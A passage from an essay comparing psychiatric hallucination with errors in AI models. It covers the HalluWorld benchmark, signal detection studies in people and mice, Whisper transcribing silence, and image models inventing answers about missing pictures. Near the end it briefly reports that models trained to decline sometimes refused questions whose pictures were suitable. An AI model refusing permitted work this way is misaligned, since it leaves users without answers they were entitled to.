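In the Holmes example, the model is given the passage in both cases. Its claim that Holmes "has no real address" is false, and therefore a hallucination, if the passage is the reference world and overrides outside knowledge, but true if the reference world is the real one. The definition also works when the model is given nothing relevant. A model that names Haruki Murakami as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature is hallucinating, because the prize records list Jon Fosse. A web-browsing agent is also hallucinating if it tries to click "Submit" on a page whose only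 buttons are "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel".

Liu and colleagues say that their definition covers the earlier ones, but its "unknown" label can exclude extrinsic hallucinations. They say that testers should not automatically treat a claim they can't evaluate as a hallucination. The summary that adds a Chinese vaccine trial to an article that never mentions China is a standard example of an extrinsic hallucination. Judged by the article alone, however, the claim is unknown, so it isn't a hallucination under their definition. A tester can count it as a hallucination by adding a rule that the article is a complete account, so that anything it leaves out counts as false. One of their own examples includes such a rule. Without it, the definition leaves out extrinsic hallucinations, which are closer to the clinical sense than the intrinsic ones it keeps.

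### HalluWorld

Most of the same team turned the definition into a test. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) uses three settings in which a computer can keep track of what is true. The first has 839 questions about a gridworld, a set of simple simulated rooms with coloured balls, locked doors, fires and floods. The second has 350 questions about chess, most of them on positions the researchers reached by adding random legal moves to real puzzles, so that models couldn't rely on familiar games. The third has 529 questions about long records of an AI agent's work at a command line.

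Some questions are about what is in plain view, and others require the model to remember earlier events, predict the effect of an action or combine several pieces of evidence. In the gridworld and command-line settings, some questions can't be answered from the evidence, and the model should say so. Software marks the answers by fixed rules. The answer key is less certain for the command-line questions, because the language model GPT-5.4 wrote them and rated how answerable they were.

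The table gives overall hallucination rates for five of the models, all from before mid-2026. "Thinking" means the model writes out reasoning before it answers. The chess figures come from the version without misleading notation.

| | Gridworld | Chess | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, thinking | 5.0% | 0.3% | 5.9% |
| o3, thinking | 6.8% | 2.0% | 10.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, thinking | 6.4% | 24.7% | 15.7% |
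| Kimi K2.6 | 9.3% | 44.5% | 56.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 28.1% | 62.9% | 51.8% |

The models' rankings are partly consistent across the three settings. GPT-5.5 does best in all of them, but Kimi K2.6's rate is a third of GPT-4o-mini's in the gridworld and higher than GPT-4o-mini's at the command line. The test conditions may explain some of the gaps. Thinking models could use about 16,000 tokens to reason, while the others had 256 tokens for the whole answer. Bean and colleagues advise testers to control for such limits, which can lower a score for reasons unrelated to what the test is meant to measure.

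Results also differed by type of question. In the gridworld, GPT-5.5 got 0.4% of questions about visible objects wrong, but 25.3% of questions that required it to predict or explain effects. Thinking raised Claude Opus 4.6's error rate on the latter from 20.1% to 25.2%. At the command line, the strongest models did worst on questions that tested whether they recognised the limits of the evidence. GPT-5.5 and o3 each got 23.1% of these wrong. Liu and colleagues conclude that hallucinations come from several distinct weaknesses, which a single overall rate conceals.

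### Hallucination and ordinary error

In their paper on the definition of hallucination, Liu and colleagues write that "we do not call every wrong answer a hallucination". They exclude planning errors, in which a model represents the situation correctly but selects a bad action, and cases where a model may represent its uncertainty correctly but give a confident answer because its training or instructions encouraged that.

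The definition excludes planning errors. A legal chess move that loses the queen is a mistake, but it makes no false claim. The definition also excludes omissions, such as a medical summary that leaves out a penicillin allergy. But it can't exclude overconfident guesses, because the formula depends only on the claims in the output. "The bridge opened in 1932" is the same false claim whether the model had the wrong date or was guessing.

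HalluWorld has a broader problem, because its hallucination rate is the share of answers that are wrong. GPT-5.5 scored 94.1% for accuracy at the command line, so its hallucination rate there is 5.9%. In one gridworld example, GPT-4o counts 15 blue balls when there are 14, and HalluWorld marks the answer as a hallucination. By that standard, a model that multiplies 17 by 24 and gets 418 instead of 408 is hallucinating, though most people would say it had miscalculated.

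Researchers who treat hallucination as a technical term are free to use it this way, but the resulting measure does badly by the standards of measurement theory. A hallucination score should measure something other than general accuracy, and here each score is 100% minus the other. Defenders of the framework can rightly answer that its value lies in making testers state the reference world, the view and the conflict policy, but those statements would be just as useful if the published figure were called an error rate.

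Bean and colleagues recommend that a definition specify what it excludes, and HalluWorld's existing questions could support a narrower definition of hallucination. Some of its gridworld questions ask only whether an object is present. If testers reported "yes" answers about absent objects separately from miscounts, they could distinguish a model that reports a nonexistent ball from one that miscounts real ones. Psychiatrists similarly distinguish hallucination from illusion, but testers could separate the two errors for a practical reason, since each may need a different fix.

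## The view that "without stimulus" can be measured without perception

A tester can check whether a model reports a ball in an empty room without knowing whether the model perceives anything. This suggests a compromise between the clinical and technical definitions. The tester could keep the first of Slade and Bentall's conditions, the absence of an appropriate stimulus, and drop the requirement of a perception-like experience. The tester would run no-signal trials, which leave out the thing the model is asked about, and count false alarms, in which the model reports it anyway. In a summary, mentioning a vaccine trial that does not appear in the article would count, but misstating the article's approval date would not.

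The best argument for this approach is that neuroscientists already do something similar with animals. "A mouse can't tell you when it's hallucinating", the neuroscientist Adam Kepecs says in Michigan Public's *Mice That Hear Imaginary Sounds May Help Explain Hallucinations In People* (2021). His team therefore used a behavioural measure taken from an older kind of hearing test.

### Hits, false alarms and the threshold for saying yes

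In *Correlates of Hallucinatory Experiences in the General Population* (2021), Moseley, Aleman and colleagues gave a typical version of that test to 594 people in laboratories. Each person listened to 72 short bursts of noise and said after each one whether they had heard speech. Half of the bursts contained a faint clip of a man reading from an instruction manual. On average, people reported speech in 74% of the bursts that contained it (hits) and 23% of those that did not (false alarms).

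A person can give many false alarms for two reasons. They may be bad at telling speech from noise, or they may say yes on weak evidence. Signal detection theory separates these by using the hit rate, *H*, and the false alarm rate, *F*, together:

- Sensitivity, *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), measures how well the person tells the two kinds of trial apart.
- The criterion, *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)], measures how much evidence they need before saying yes. A negative value means that they say yes readily.

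The function *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. Here are two imaginary listeners:

| | Listener A | Listener B |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 84% | 93% |
| False alarms | 16% | 31% |
| *d′* | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| *c* | 0.0 | −0.5 |

Listener B hears just as well but gives almost twice as many false alarms because B has a lower threshold for saying yes. If B's hit rate had been only 84%, *d′* would have fallen to about 1.5, and the extra false alarms would have indicated poorer hearing.

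People who hallucinate tend to resemble listener B. *Hallucinations and auditory-verbal signal detection studies* (Medcalf-Bell, Moseley and Barkus, 2026) combined 15 studies with 1,391 participants and found that hallucinations were associated with a lower threshold for reporting a voice. The difference was a little over half a standard deviation. It was larger among patients, but only five of the studies, with 210 people, included patients, and results varied so much between studies that a new one could plausibly find the opposite. Some people who are prone to hallucinations may also be less sensitive. In *Hallucination Proneness is Linked to Over-Reliance on Internal Priors for Noisy Speech*, Batkovskyte, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) played distorted words and similar-sounding nonsense to 92 people. Those who reported more unusual perceptions in daily life were worse at telling the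 two apart and readier to report a word.

However, false alarms are a weak predictor of any one person's hallucinations. In the study by Moseley and colleagues, people's false alarm rates correlated at only 0.14 with the number of hallucinatory experiences they reported. One reason may be that false alarms include guesses, in which an unsure listener presses "yes" without having hallucinated a voice.

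### Confident false alarms in mice

Schmack, Bosc, Kepecs and colleagues (2021), in *Striatal dopamine mediates hallucination-like perception in mice*, tried to remove the guesses by measuring confidence. Their own summary, reposted on MindBlog as *How dopamine leads to hallucinations* (2021), describes the matching tasks they built for people and mice. Both species listened to noise that contained a tone on half of the trials. People pressed one of two buttons to say whether they had heard the tone, then moved a cursor along a slider to show how sure they were. Mice poked their noses into one of two ports, then waited for a reward. A mouse has more reason to keep waiting if it is sure it chose correctly, so the team treated waiting time as a measure of confidence.

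They defined hallucination-like percepts as "high-confidence false detections". When a mouse chose the "tone" port after hearing only noise, the team counted a hallucination-like percept if the mouse waited a long time for the reward, and an ordinary false alarm if it soon gave up.

The researchers needed outside evidence that this measure was related to hallucination, and in people it came from a questionnaire. Participants who had more hallucination-like percepts in the task also reported more spontaneous hallucinations in daily life, although none had a psychiatric diagnosis (Bhandari, 2021, *Mice with hallucination-like behaviors reveal insight into psychotic illness*).

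In mice, the team used two things known to promote hallucinations in people. One was ketamine, an anaesthetic that can distort sight and sound and trigger psychotic episodes in healthy people. The other was expectation, which the team raised by playing the tone more often. Both made the mice give confident false alarms more often.

Drugs that treat hallucinations block dopamine, a chemical that carries signals between nerve cells, so the researchers then tracked dopamine in the striatum, deep in the brain. On trials that ended in a hallucination-like percept, dopamine was already raised before the noise began. When they used light to boost dopamine in the tail of the striatum, the mice had more of these percepts, and haloperidol, an antipsychotic, reversed the effect. This is much stronger evidence of a cause than a correlation would be, because the researchers changed the dopamine level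 themselves.

Schmack and colleagues conclude that extra dopamine makes the brain rely too much on its expectations and too little on the senses. The same may not hold for every false perception in people. *Pharmacological Enhancement of Dopamine Neurotransmission Does Not Affect Illusory Pattern Perception* reports an experiment in which healthy volunteers took L-DOPA, which the body turns into dopamine. The researchers had predicted that the volunteers would see more objects in images of pure noise, but the drug made no difference. This result limits the conclusion from the mice but doesn't contradict it, because the test used vision and L-DOPA acts on far more of the brain than the light used in the mice.

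The team was careful with its wording. In an interview with Cashin-Garbutt (2021), *Towards a mechanistic understanding of psychosis*, Katharina Schmack said that the task engages "some of the mechanisms that we think are also implicated in hallucinations". Her abstract in a later set of workshop proceedings, *Antibody-mediated autoimmunity in symptom-based disorders*, is titled "Hallucinating mice", without that qualification.

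The mouse experiments support the compromise less fully than they seem to. Schmack and colleagues measured hallucination-like perception without asking the mice about their experiences, but mice can hear, and the team took a confident false alarm as evidence that a mouse had heard something. A text model may have no experiences for its false alarms to be evidence of. That possibility matters a great deal if a tester cites the mice to show that the model hallucinates, but not if the tester only wants to know how often the model reports absent things.

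### Whether people see what they report

Researchers can test whether a person's confident false alarm reflects a perception by comparing the report with activity in the brain's visual areas. In *Expectation Cues and False Percepts Generate Stimulus-Specific Activity in Distinct Layers*, Haarsma, Deveci and colleagues (2023) showed brief patches of visual noise to 25 people in a brain scanner. Half of the patches contained a faint grating, parallel stripes that tilted left or right. After each patch, people chose a tilt and rated how sure they were that they had seen a grating, from 1 ("I did not see a grating") to 4 ("I am sure I saw a grating").

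On 36% of the noise-only trials, people gave a rating of 3 or 4. In the middle layers of V2, an early visual area, the scanner picked up activity that matched the tilt they reported, but only when they were confident. Twenty-five people is a small sample, but the result suggests that confidence ratings separate false perceptions from guesses. Haarsma, Hetenyi and Kok (2025), in *Shared and Diverging Neural Dynamics Underlying False and Veridical Perception*, repeated the task with a different kind of brain recording. They found confident false alarms on 34% of noise-only trials, again with brain signals that matched the reported tilt.

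The design probably contributed to rates this high. During practice the day before, every patch had contained a grating. In the scanner, people had to answer on each trial which way the grating tilted before answering whether there was one. Afterwards, people in the 2023 study guessed that only 14% of the patches had been pure noise, when 50% had been. A test for language models can have the same fault. If every question is about when a contract expires, and none is about whether the contract gives an expiry date, the questions imply that it does.

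The link with everyday hallucination was again modest. In a separate online experiment with 100 people, those who were more confident on noise-only trials tended to report more unusual perceptions in daily life (correlation 0.22). Confidence was not significantly correlated with delusional thinking (0.13). One would hope for this pattern from a measure of false perception, but the two correlations are too close to show that they really differ.

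Another way to check that false alarms are more than a habit of saying yes is to test whether they depend on what is in the noise. Weilnhammer, Murai and Whitney (2024), in *Dynamic predictive templates in perception*, reanalysed data from 22 people who had looked for near-vertical gratings in random noise. People were more likely to report a grating when the noise happened to contain more near-vertical structure. Someone pressing "yes" regardless of the image would not have shown this pattern.

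This evidence also makes the false alarms look less like hallucinations. If the noise resembles a grating, seeing one is closer to an illusion, like seeing a face in a curtain. Haarsma and colleagues had tried to avoid the problem by choosing four noise patches with hardly any stripe-like structure. Even so, people in the 2023 study tended to see a particular tilt in three of the four. The brain results held up when the researchers corrected for this, but the tendency shows how hard it is to make a picture with nothing in it.

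### False alarms from expectation and from reward

Confidence ratings do not remove every false alarm unrelated to perception. In *Refining mechanistic models of hallucinations for enhanced translatability*, Buck, Iigaya and Horga (2025) stress that "not all false alarms reflect true hallucinations" and use a mathematical model to show why.

Their example is a person in a noisy subway station who has to decide whether someone has just called their name. The person's percept, which the model treats as a probability that the name was called, combines the evidence from the ears with an expectation formed beforehand:

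logit(percept) = logit(expectation) + logit(evidence)

The logit of a probability *p* is ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)]. It is 0 when *p* is 0.5, positive above that and negative below, so evidence of 0.5 favours neither answer and leaves the expectation unchanged. What the person then says also depends on how rewarding it would be to say yes. In the model, the person says yes if

logit(percept) + logit(reward expectation) ≥ 0

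where the reward expectation is the probability that a "yes" will pay off.

Suppose that nobody called, and the sound was uninformative (0.5). The person thought a call unlikely (0.2) but expected a high reward for saying yes (0.9), perhaps because they were hoping to meet a friend. The percept stays at 0.2 because the evidence added nothing. The sum of logit(0.2), which is −1.39, and logit(0.9), which is 2.20, is positive (0.81), so the person says yes. This is a false alarm, although the person perceived, if anything, that nobody called. With the same percept, the person would have said yes at any reward expectation of 0.8 or more.

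The table compares this case with one in which the person strongly expected a call and had no special reason to say yes.

| | Driven by reward | Driven by expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Evidence | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Percept | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Reward expectation | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Answer | Yes | Yes |
| Confidence that the name was called | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Confidence in the decision | 0.69 | 0.8 |

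Only the expectation-driven false alarm resembles a hallucination, because only in that case does the percept itself favour a call. A simple count would treat the two false alarms alike. Confidence ratings separate them if the tester asks "How sure are you that your name was called?", since the rating is 0.8 for the expectation-driven false alarm and 0.2 for the other. If the tester asks "How sure are you of your answer?", the ratings are 0.8 and 0.69, because confidence in a decision includes the expected reward, and the tester might class both as confident.

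This is a problem for the mouse experiments, because a mouse that waits for a reward expects its answer to be rewarded. Buck and colleagues point out that when tasks of this kind reward people, they usually do so for correct answers, which makes it hard to tell an expectation of the signal from an expectation of the reward. Schmack and colleagues could partly separate the two by measuring dopamine in the mice's brains. Dopamine in the ventral striatum followed reward expectations, while dopamine in the tail of the striatum was more consistent with an expectation of the tone. Since boosting dopamine in the tail induced hallucination-like percepts, the perceptual explanation is more likely, but waiting times alone could not have shown this.

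Behaviour in the usual tasks also cannot settle what causes hallucinations in people. Buck and colleagues simulated people who began with a bias towards answering "yes" and were slow to unlearn it. The simulated people gave more "yes" answers and more confident false alarms, as people prone to hallucinations do, whether the bias was in what they expected to hear or in what they expected to gain.

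The researchers propose a task that independently varies how often the signal occurs and how often a "yes" earns an extra reward, in separate blocks of trials. Expectation is the more likely cause of a person's false alarms if they rise mainly when signals become more common, and reward is more likely if they rise mainly when "yes" is rewarded more often. Support for this design so far comes mostly from simulations, although the team says early data from an ongoing study fit the model.

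### A no-signal test for a language model

Most of this design would work for a text model. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a model invents allergies. The tester collects 200 discharge letters, half of which record a penicillin allergy and half of which mention no allergies. The tester gives the model one letter at a time and asks whether the letter records a penicillin allergy. The letters that mention no allergies are the no-signal trials. Researchers have already run similar tests on speech and image models, where the tester can supply silence or a blank picture.

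The tester can also vary the payoff, as Buck and colleagues suggest. This matters because developers often train and rank models by scores that reward a lucky guess more than an admission of ignorance. In the following made-up results, the tester runs the letters twice, the second time warning the model that a wrong "yes" carries a heavy penalty.

| | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Real allergies reported, out of 100 | 93 | 69 |
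| Absent allergies reported, out of 100 | 31 | 7 |
| *d′* | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| *c* | −0.5 | 0.5 |

The warning made the model less likely to report an allergy, but no better at telling the letters apart. It now misses 31 real allergies instead of seven, and a missed allergy is more dangerous for patients than an invented one. A hospital that looked only at false alarms would think the warning had fixed most of the problem.

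Confidence ratings also transfer, provided the tester takes care in obtaining them. The tester could ask the model to rate its confidence that the letter records an allergy, or read off the probability the model gave to "yes" before the software picked a word. Neither measure is obviously equivalent to a mouse's waiting time, because the mouse gives something up by waiting. The tester should at least check that the model is right more often when its confidence is higher. Haarsma and colleagues checked this in their volunteers, who identified 90% of real tilts correctly when they were confident and 75% when they were not.

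A mouse learns over many trials how common the tone is and carries that expectation into the next trial, but a model that receives each letter in a fresh prompt learns nothing from the previous ones. To study the effect of expectation in a model, the tester would have to put a series of letters into one prompt or tell the model how many letters record an allergy.

The method suits only some of the errors that researchers now call hallucinations. A false alarm rate requires a known number of chances for a false alarm, such as the 100 in the allergy test. A free summary has no such number, because there is no limit to the unsupported claims the model could have added. The tester can count the unsupported claims in the summary, as source-based tests do, but can't calculate *d′* or *c* without turning the task into a set of specific questions.

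The evidence that connects confident false alarms with hallucination does not transfer to language models. In people, that evidence is the correlation between such false alarms and self-reported hallucinations, which was weak in both studies that give a figure (0.14 and 0.22). Mice can't fill in questionnaires, but their brains are similar enough to ours for ketamine and haloperidol to serve as a check. A language model has no dopamine for a drug to act on. A tester could give it the questionnaire that Moseley and colleagues used, which includes a question about hearing sounds that nothing nearby explains. But the model's training text contains many human descriptions of such experiences, so a "yes" would not be independent evidence that it has them.

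A no-signal test for models therefore needs a different kind of validation. The hospital could compare each model's false alarm rate on the 200 letters with how often it invents allergies in everyday use, which staff can measure by checking a sample of its notes against the patients' records. If the models that do worse on the test also invent more allergies on the wards, the test is useful for choosing between them, whether or not anyone calls the errors hallucinations.

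## Speech and image models tested with nothing to hear or see

A no-signal trial is easier to set up for a model that takes sound or pictures, because the tester can supply a silent recording or leave the picture out. Errors on such trials may also deserve the word "hallucination" more than errors in text do, according to de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026), a Dutch team of psychiatrists and neuroscientists. In *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, they call a text model's inventions confabulations but think "hallucination" fits speech-to-text software. If such software writes words over a silent recording, the transcript contains speech that nobody uttered, much like the voice the man hears in the silent room. The team describes the analogy as "functional rather than experiential". The software computes which text probably goes with a sound but does not hear in the human sense.

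In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, the engineers Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) also prefer "confabulation" for most errors in text and "hallucination" for false speech in a transcript. They exclude ordinary mishearings, such as "this guy" for "the sky", which a psychiatrist would consider closer to illusion.

De Boer and colleagues point out that false speech is more likely in both people and software when the signal is weak. A person's odds of hallucinating rise by a factor of 1.02 with each decibel of hearing loss, so a loss of 30 decibels would go with odds about 1.8 times as high. Their comparison of content is less convincing. Hallucinated voices often threaten or insult the people who hear them, and in a 2024 study of speech software by Allison Koenecke and colleagues, 38% of the inventions were also harmful, for example because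 they described violence. But that study used recordings of people talking, collected for research on aphasia (a language impairment), and only about 1% of the transcripts contained an invention. The same software most often writes "thank you" when a recording contains no speech.

### Whisper on silence and noise

The software is Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022 after training it on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet. One half converts up to 30 seconds of sound into numbers. The other half, in effect a language model, uses those numbers to write the transcript one token at a time. When nobody speaks, the correct transcript is empty, so any word is an error and the tester can identify it without a judge.

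Whisper also computes the probability that a recording contains no speech. Its standard filter discards the transcript if that probability is above 0.6 and the model gave the text a low probability.

Barański and colleagues ran the speech recognition model Whisper large-v3 on 301,317 recordings without music or human voices, and it produced letters or numbers for 40.3% of them. Other researchers have published rates between 21% and almost 100% for the same version.

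Part of the spread comes from what each team counted. Three teams used the same 8,732 recordings of city sounds, such as jackhammers and idling engines. Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues (2025), in *Calm-Whisper*, counted any output and got 99.97%. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, counted the recordings that the standard filter would accept as speech and got 95.98%. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, got the lowest figure, 76.08%. They describe a filter that discards a transcript whenever the no-speech probability is above 0.6, however probable the text. The gap between the last two figures suggests that for about a fifth of the recordings, Whisper gave a high probability of no speech but still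 produced text that it scored as probable.

The choice of recordings matters as much. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, found that Whisper wrote words for 61.9% of 42 recordings of silence and 99.9% of 4,421 real recordings without voices. The first figure represents 26 recordings, so one more or fewer would change it by over two percentage points. The second is high because Zolkepli chose the real recordings by running large-v3 on a large amount of audio and keeping clips where it wrote words although a separate program detected no speech.

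Aparin and colleagues report a combined rate of 86.88% for three collections. One collection still includes some clips labelled as speech, music or human sounds, but removing them hardly changed the rate for that collection.

| | Recordings | What counts as an error | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barański and colleagues | 301,317 noises and silences | Letters or numbers | 40.3% |
| Wang and colleagues | 8,732 city sounds | Any output | 99.97% |
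| Aparin and colleagues | The same city sounds | Accepted by the standard filter | 95.98% |
| Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala | The same city sounds | Text left by a stricter filter | 76.08% |
| Aparin and colleagues | 26,963 clips from three collections | Accepted by the standard filter | 86.88% |
| Zolkepli | 42 silences | Words | 61.9% |
| Zolkepli | 4,421 clips chosen for past failures | Words | 99.9% |

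Clip length also affects how often Whisper writes text. When Barański and colleagues cut or joined 200 sounds to set lengths, Whisper wrote text on 52.1% of one-second clips, 11.6% of ten-second clips and 62.3% of thirty-second clips.

These rates don't measure how often users will encounter the problem. Zolkepli's search for failures gives a better idea, as it found them in 54.7% of clips from a collection of YouTube sounds but in only 0.41% of clips from podcasts and videos already trimmed to the speech. A doctor who dictates a letter will seldom see an invented sentence, but one who leaves a recorder running through a whole appointment may see many.

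Noise is harder to classify than silence. ICD-11 treats hearing voices in running water as an illusion, so words transcribed from the sound of a tap might count as an illusion too. That seems wrong for most of Whisper's output on noise, because the text depends so little on the sound. "Thank you" and "thanks for watching" made up about 35% of the inventions that Barański and colleagues collected, which suggests that Whisper learned from captioned videos. When they changed the length of a sound, Whisper usually produced different text. A few transcripts do depend on the sound. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala give the example of a barking dog that Whisper transcribed as "dog, dog, dog, dog", which describes the recording rather than transcribing it.

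### Quieter software that misses speech

A speech recogniser that never wrote anything would make no errors on silence. Wang and colleagues came close to this when they retrained the whole text-writing half of Whisper on noise paired with empty transcripts. Its rate of false transcripts on city sounds fell to 0.01%, but its word error rate on real speech rose to 100%. They got a better version by retraining only three of the 20 attention heads, the components that control which earlier material influences the next token, in each layer. By switching heads off, they had found that these three accounted for over three quarters of the false transcripts.

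Two other teams left Whisper's parameters unchanged and altered its internal activity while it ran. Aparin and colleagues compared the activity when Whisper produced false text with the activity when it didn't, and shifted the activity towards the second pattern. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala made a similar comparison and removed the component that differed, but only when Whisper already assigned some probability to the recording containing no speech.

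Zolkepli used speech software to read aloud thousands of the sentences that Whisper tends to invent, then trained Whisper on those recordings together with noise, so that "thank you for watching" was the right transcript only some of the time. Zolkepli compared 33 pairs of training runs that differed only in whether they included the spoken phrases. Including them reduced false text on recordings without voices in 31 pairs and improved the recognition of real phrases in 32.

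| | False text before | False text after | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 99.97% of city sounds | 15.51% | Word errors in clear English up from 2.12% to 2.19% |
| Aparin and colleagues | 86.88% of three collections | 27.33% | Character errors in Chinese up from 9.29% to 59.92% |
| Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala | 76.08% of city sounds | 2.74% | Clear speech wrongly discarded up from 0.04% to 2.86% |
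| Zolkepli | 61.9% of silences | 2.4% | Average character errors in 58 languages up from 30.5% to 39.8% |

The fix by Wang and colleagues seems to do almost no harm to speech transcription, but they checked this only in English. Zolkepli's best version also changed little in English (the word error rate rose from 3.5% to 4.1%) but got worse in other languages, so an English test can miss most of the damage.

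Among five existing versions of Whisper, those that wrote less when given noise also tended to miss more real speech. One version, adapted for Malay, wrote words for just 9.3% of non-speech sounds but recovered only 41.1% of spoken phrases, compared with 69.8% for large-v3. In signal detection terms, it had mainly raised its threshold for writing anything. Zolkepli's best version improved on both measures, recovering 82.7% of the phrases, but it still wrote words for 47.8% of the real recordings without voices.

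A simpler remedy is to run a voice detector first and pass only the parts with speech to Whisper. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala found that such a system cut the average rate on three collections to 5.24% without discarding any of the test speech. That may be enough for a hospital. But the score then measures the detector and Whisper together, and Whisper would still write "thank you" whenever the detector let a noise through.

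### Questions about pictures that nobody attached

Models that take both text and pictures make a similar error. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote a test called Phantom-0, which has 200 questions about pictures, ten in each of 20 categories. They sent the questions to models with no pictures attached. One question asks for the number on a licence plate, and another asks what type of fracture is visible in a chest X-ray. GPT-5 judged the replies, and a reply counted as a "mirage" if it neither mentioned the missing picture nor expressed any doubt.

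The models, among them GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. Gemini 3 Pro gave the licence plate as BYR 3342, from Texas, and said a crowd had exactly 98 people. Asked about the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. When the team added a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, most models' mirage rates rose to between 90% and 100%.

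These errors could do harm in medicine. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without providing any images. It often found nothing wrong or gave no diagnosis, but overall it more often named a disease, including heart attacks and melanoma. A patient whose photograph failed to upload could end up seeing a surgeon because of the reply.

The mirage rate probably includes some replies that were not mirages, because the judge checked only for doubt or a mention of the missing picture. A refusal to read out a licence plate on privacy grounds would count as a mirage. Every question also implies that there is a picture, much as Haarsma and colleagues' task implied to volunteers that there was a grating. In the medical experiment, the prompt stated that one image was attached. The rates therefore reflect responses to a false premise as well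 as to a missing stimulus. The models tested are now about a year old.

Later results are similar for models without special training. Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, found rates between 57.3% and 75.0% in 14 models, on a test that included blank and unrelated pictures. They cut the rate to 7.5% with a separate program that checks whether the picture matches the question and withholds the answer if it doesn't. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) trained the models themselves, which lowered rates from 45–88% to 3–18% across ten base models. Mirages on blank pictures disappeared, and the remaining ones came from pictures of the right general kind that did not belong to the question. As with Whisper, the fix had a drawback, because the models sometimes declined to answer even when the picture was suitable.

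Mirages also distort the tests that developers use to show how well a model understands pictures. Asadi and colleagues removed the pictures from six of these tests, and four models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy on average. Guessing explains some of this, since a model that normally gets 75% right on a yes-or-no test would keep two thirds of its score by answering at random. Other results in *Mirage* suggest that Gemini 3 Pro relied on the pictures more than the average implies. It answered 758 of 2,000 medical questions correctly without pictures (38%) and 78% with them, so it kept about half of its accuracy.

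The team then trained a small text-only model on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same test, it outscored all the leading models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It had learned patterns in the wording of the test's questions and answers, which the radiologists had no chance to study. A high score on this test is therefore poor evidence that a model looked at an X-ray.

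### What happens inside the model

When GPT-5.1 was told that the picture was missing and asked for its best guess, it got fewer answers right than when it answered as if the picture were there. Asadi and colleagues infer that a mirage is more than an ordinary guess. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) propose two kinds of mirage. In the first, the model answers from an internal state like the one a real picture would produce. In the second, it works out the answer from the wording of the question alone. Only the first kind would resemble a false perception, even functionally.

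They looked for evidence in two open models, this time with the pictures present. They labelled an answer a mirage if the model gave nearly the same answer without the picture. This is only a rough guide, since a model can use a picture and still reach the answer it would have guessed. They then trained simple classifiers to recognise mirages from the model's internal activity, using pairs of questions that differed only in phrasing. The classifiers were right 57% to 81% of the time, depending on the model and the test, compared with 50% by chance. A classifier given only the answers' text did worse.

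Another classifier used the difference between activity with and without the picture, and reached 97% on a radiology test. That figure is less impressive because the researchers had also defined mirages by comparing answers with and without the picture, which gave this classifier an advantage.

The case for two kinds of mirage rests mainly on the same radiology test, where mirages were easiest to recognise. Its questions contain few clues, so Ben-Levi and colleagues hypothesise that mirages there mostly involve a false internal picture, while the other tests mix the two kinds. One of their checks failed to support a simple version of this hypothesis. When they trained classifiers only on questions from the other tests that a person would need the picture to answer, accuracy did not improve. They also found no sign of mirages in the components that first process a picture.

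The brain studies by Haarsma and colleagues went further, because the activity they recorded matched the particular tilt a person reported. A comparable finding in a model would be that researchers could identify "kidney" or "heart muscle" as visual content in its internal activity before it wrote the word.

### A missing picture and a missing object

Asadi and colleagues argue that a mirage is not a hallucination. They use "hallucination" for unsupported details within a task that otherwise makes sense, such as an invented citation in an essay or an extra object in the description of a real picture. In a mirage, the model invents the picture itself and bases everything else on it. They add that a mirage, unlike most hallucinations, can be entirely correct.

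Psychiatrists would probably swap the labels. A confident description of an X-ray that nobody supplied is the closest thing in AI testing to Slade and Bentall's first condition, since it reads as a report of perception but has no stimulus. A real mirage is an illusion because it does have a stimulus, as the "water" on a hot road is light from the sky. The distinction is still useful whatever the names, because a tester can detect an invented picture by not attaching one, but needs pictures with known contents to detect an invented object.

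Researchers have long measured how often models invent objects, which they call "object hallucination". Ben-Levi and colleagues mention two of the standard tests. CHAIR, from 2018, compares the objects named in a caption with those in the picture. POPE, from 2023, uses yes-or-no questions about whether particular objects are present, and includes a known number of no-signal trials, in which the object is absent.

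These errors are usually closer to illusion than a mirage is, because the model misreads a real scene. But CHAIR and POPE would record the same error for both cases in Blom's example of the empty chair. If a model reports a person in a picture of an empty room, it may have mistaken the chair for someone crouching, or added a sitter because chairs often have one. A tester could tell the two cases apart by removing the chair from the picture and asking again.

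### What a scanner could not have measured

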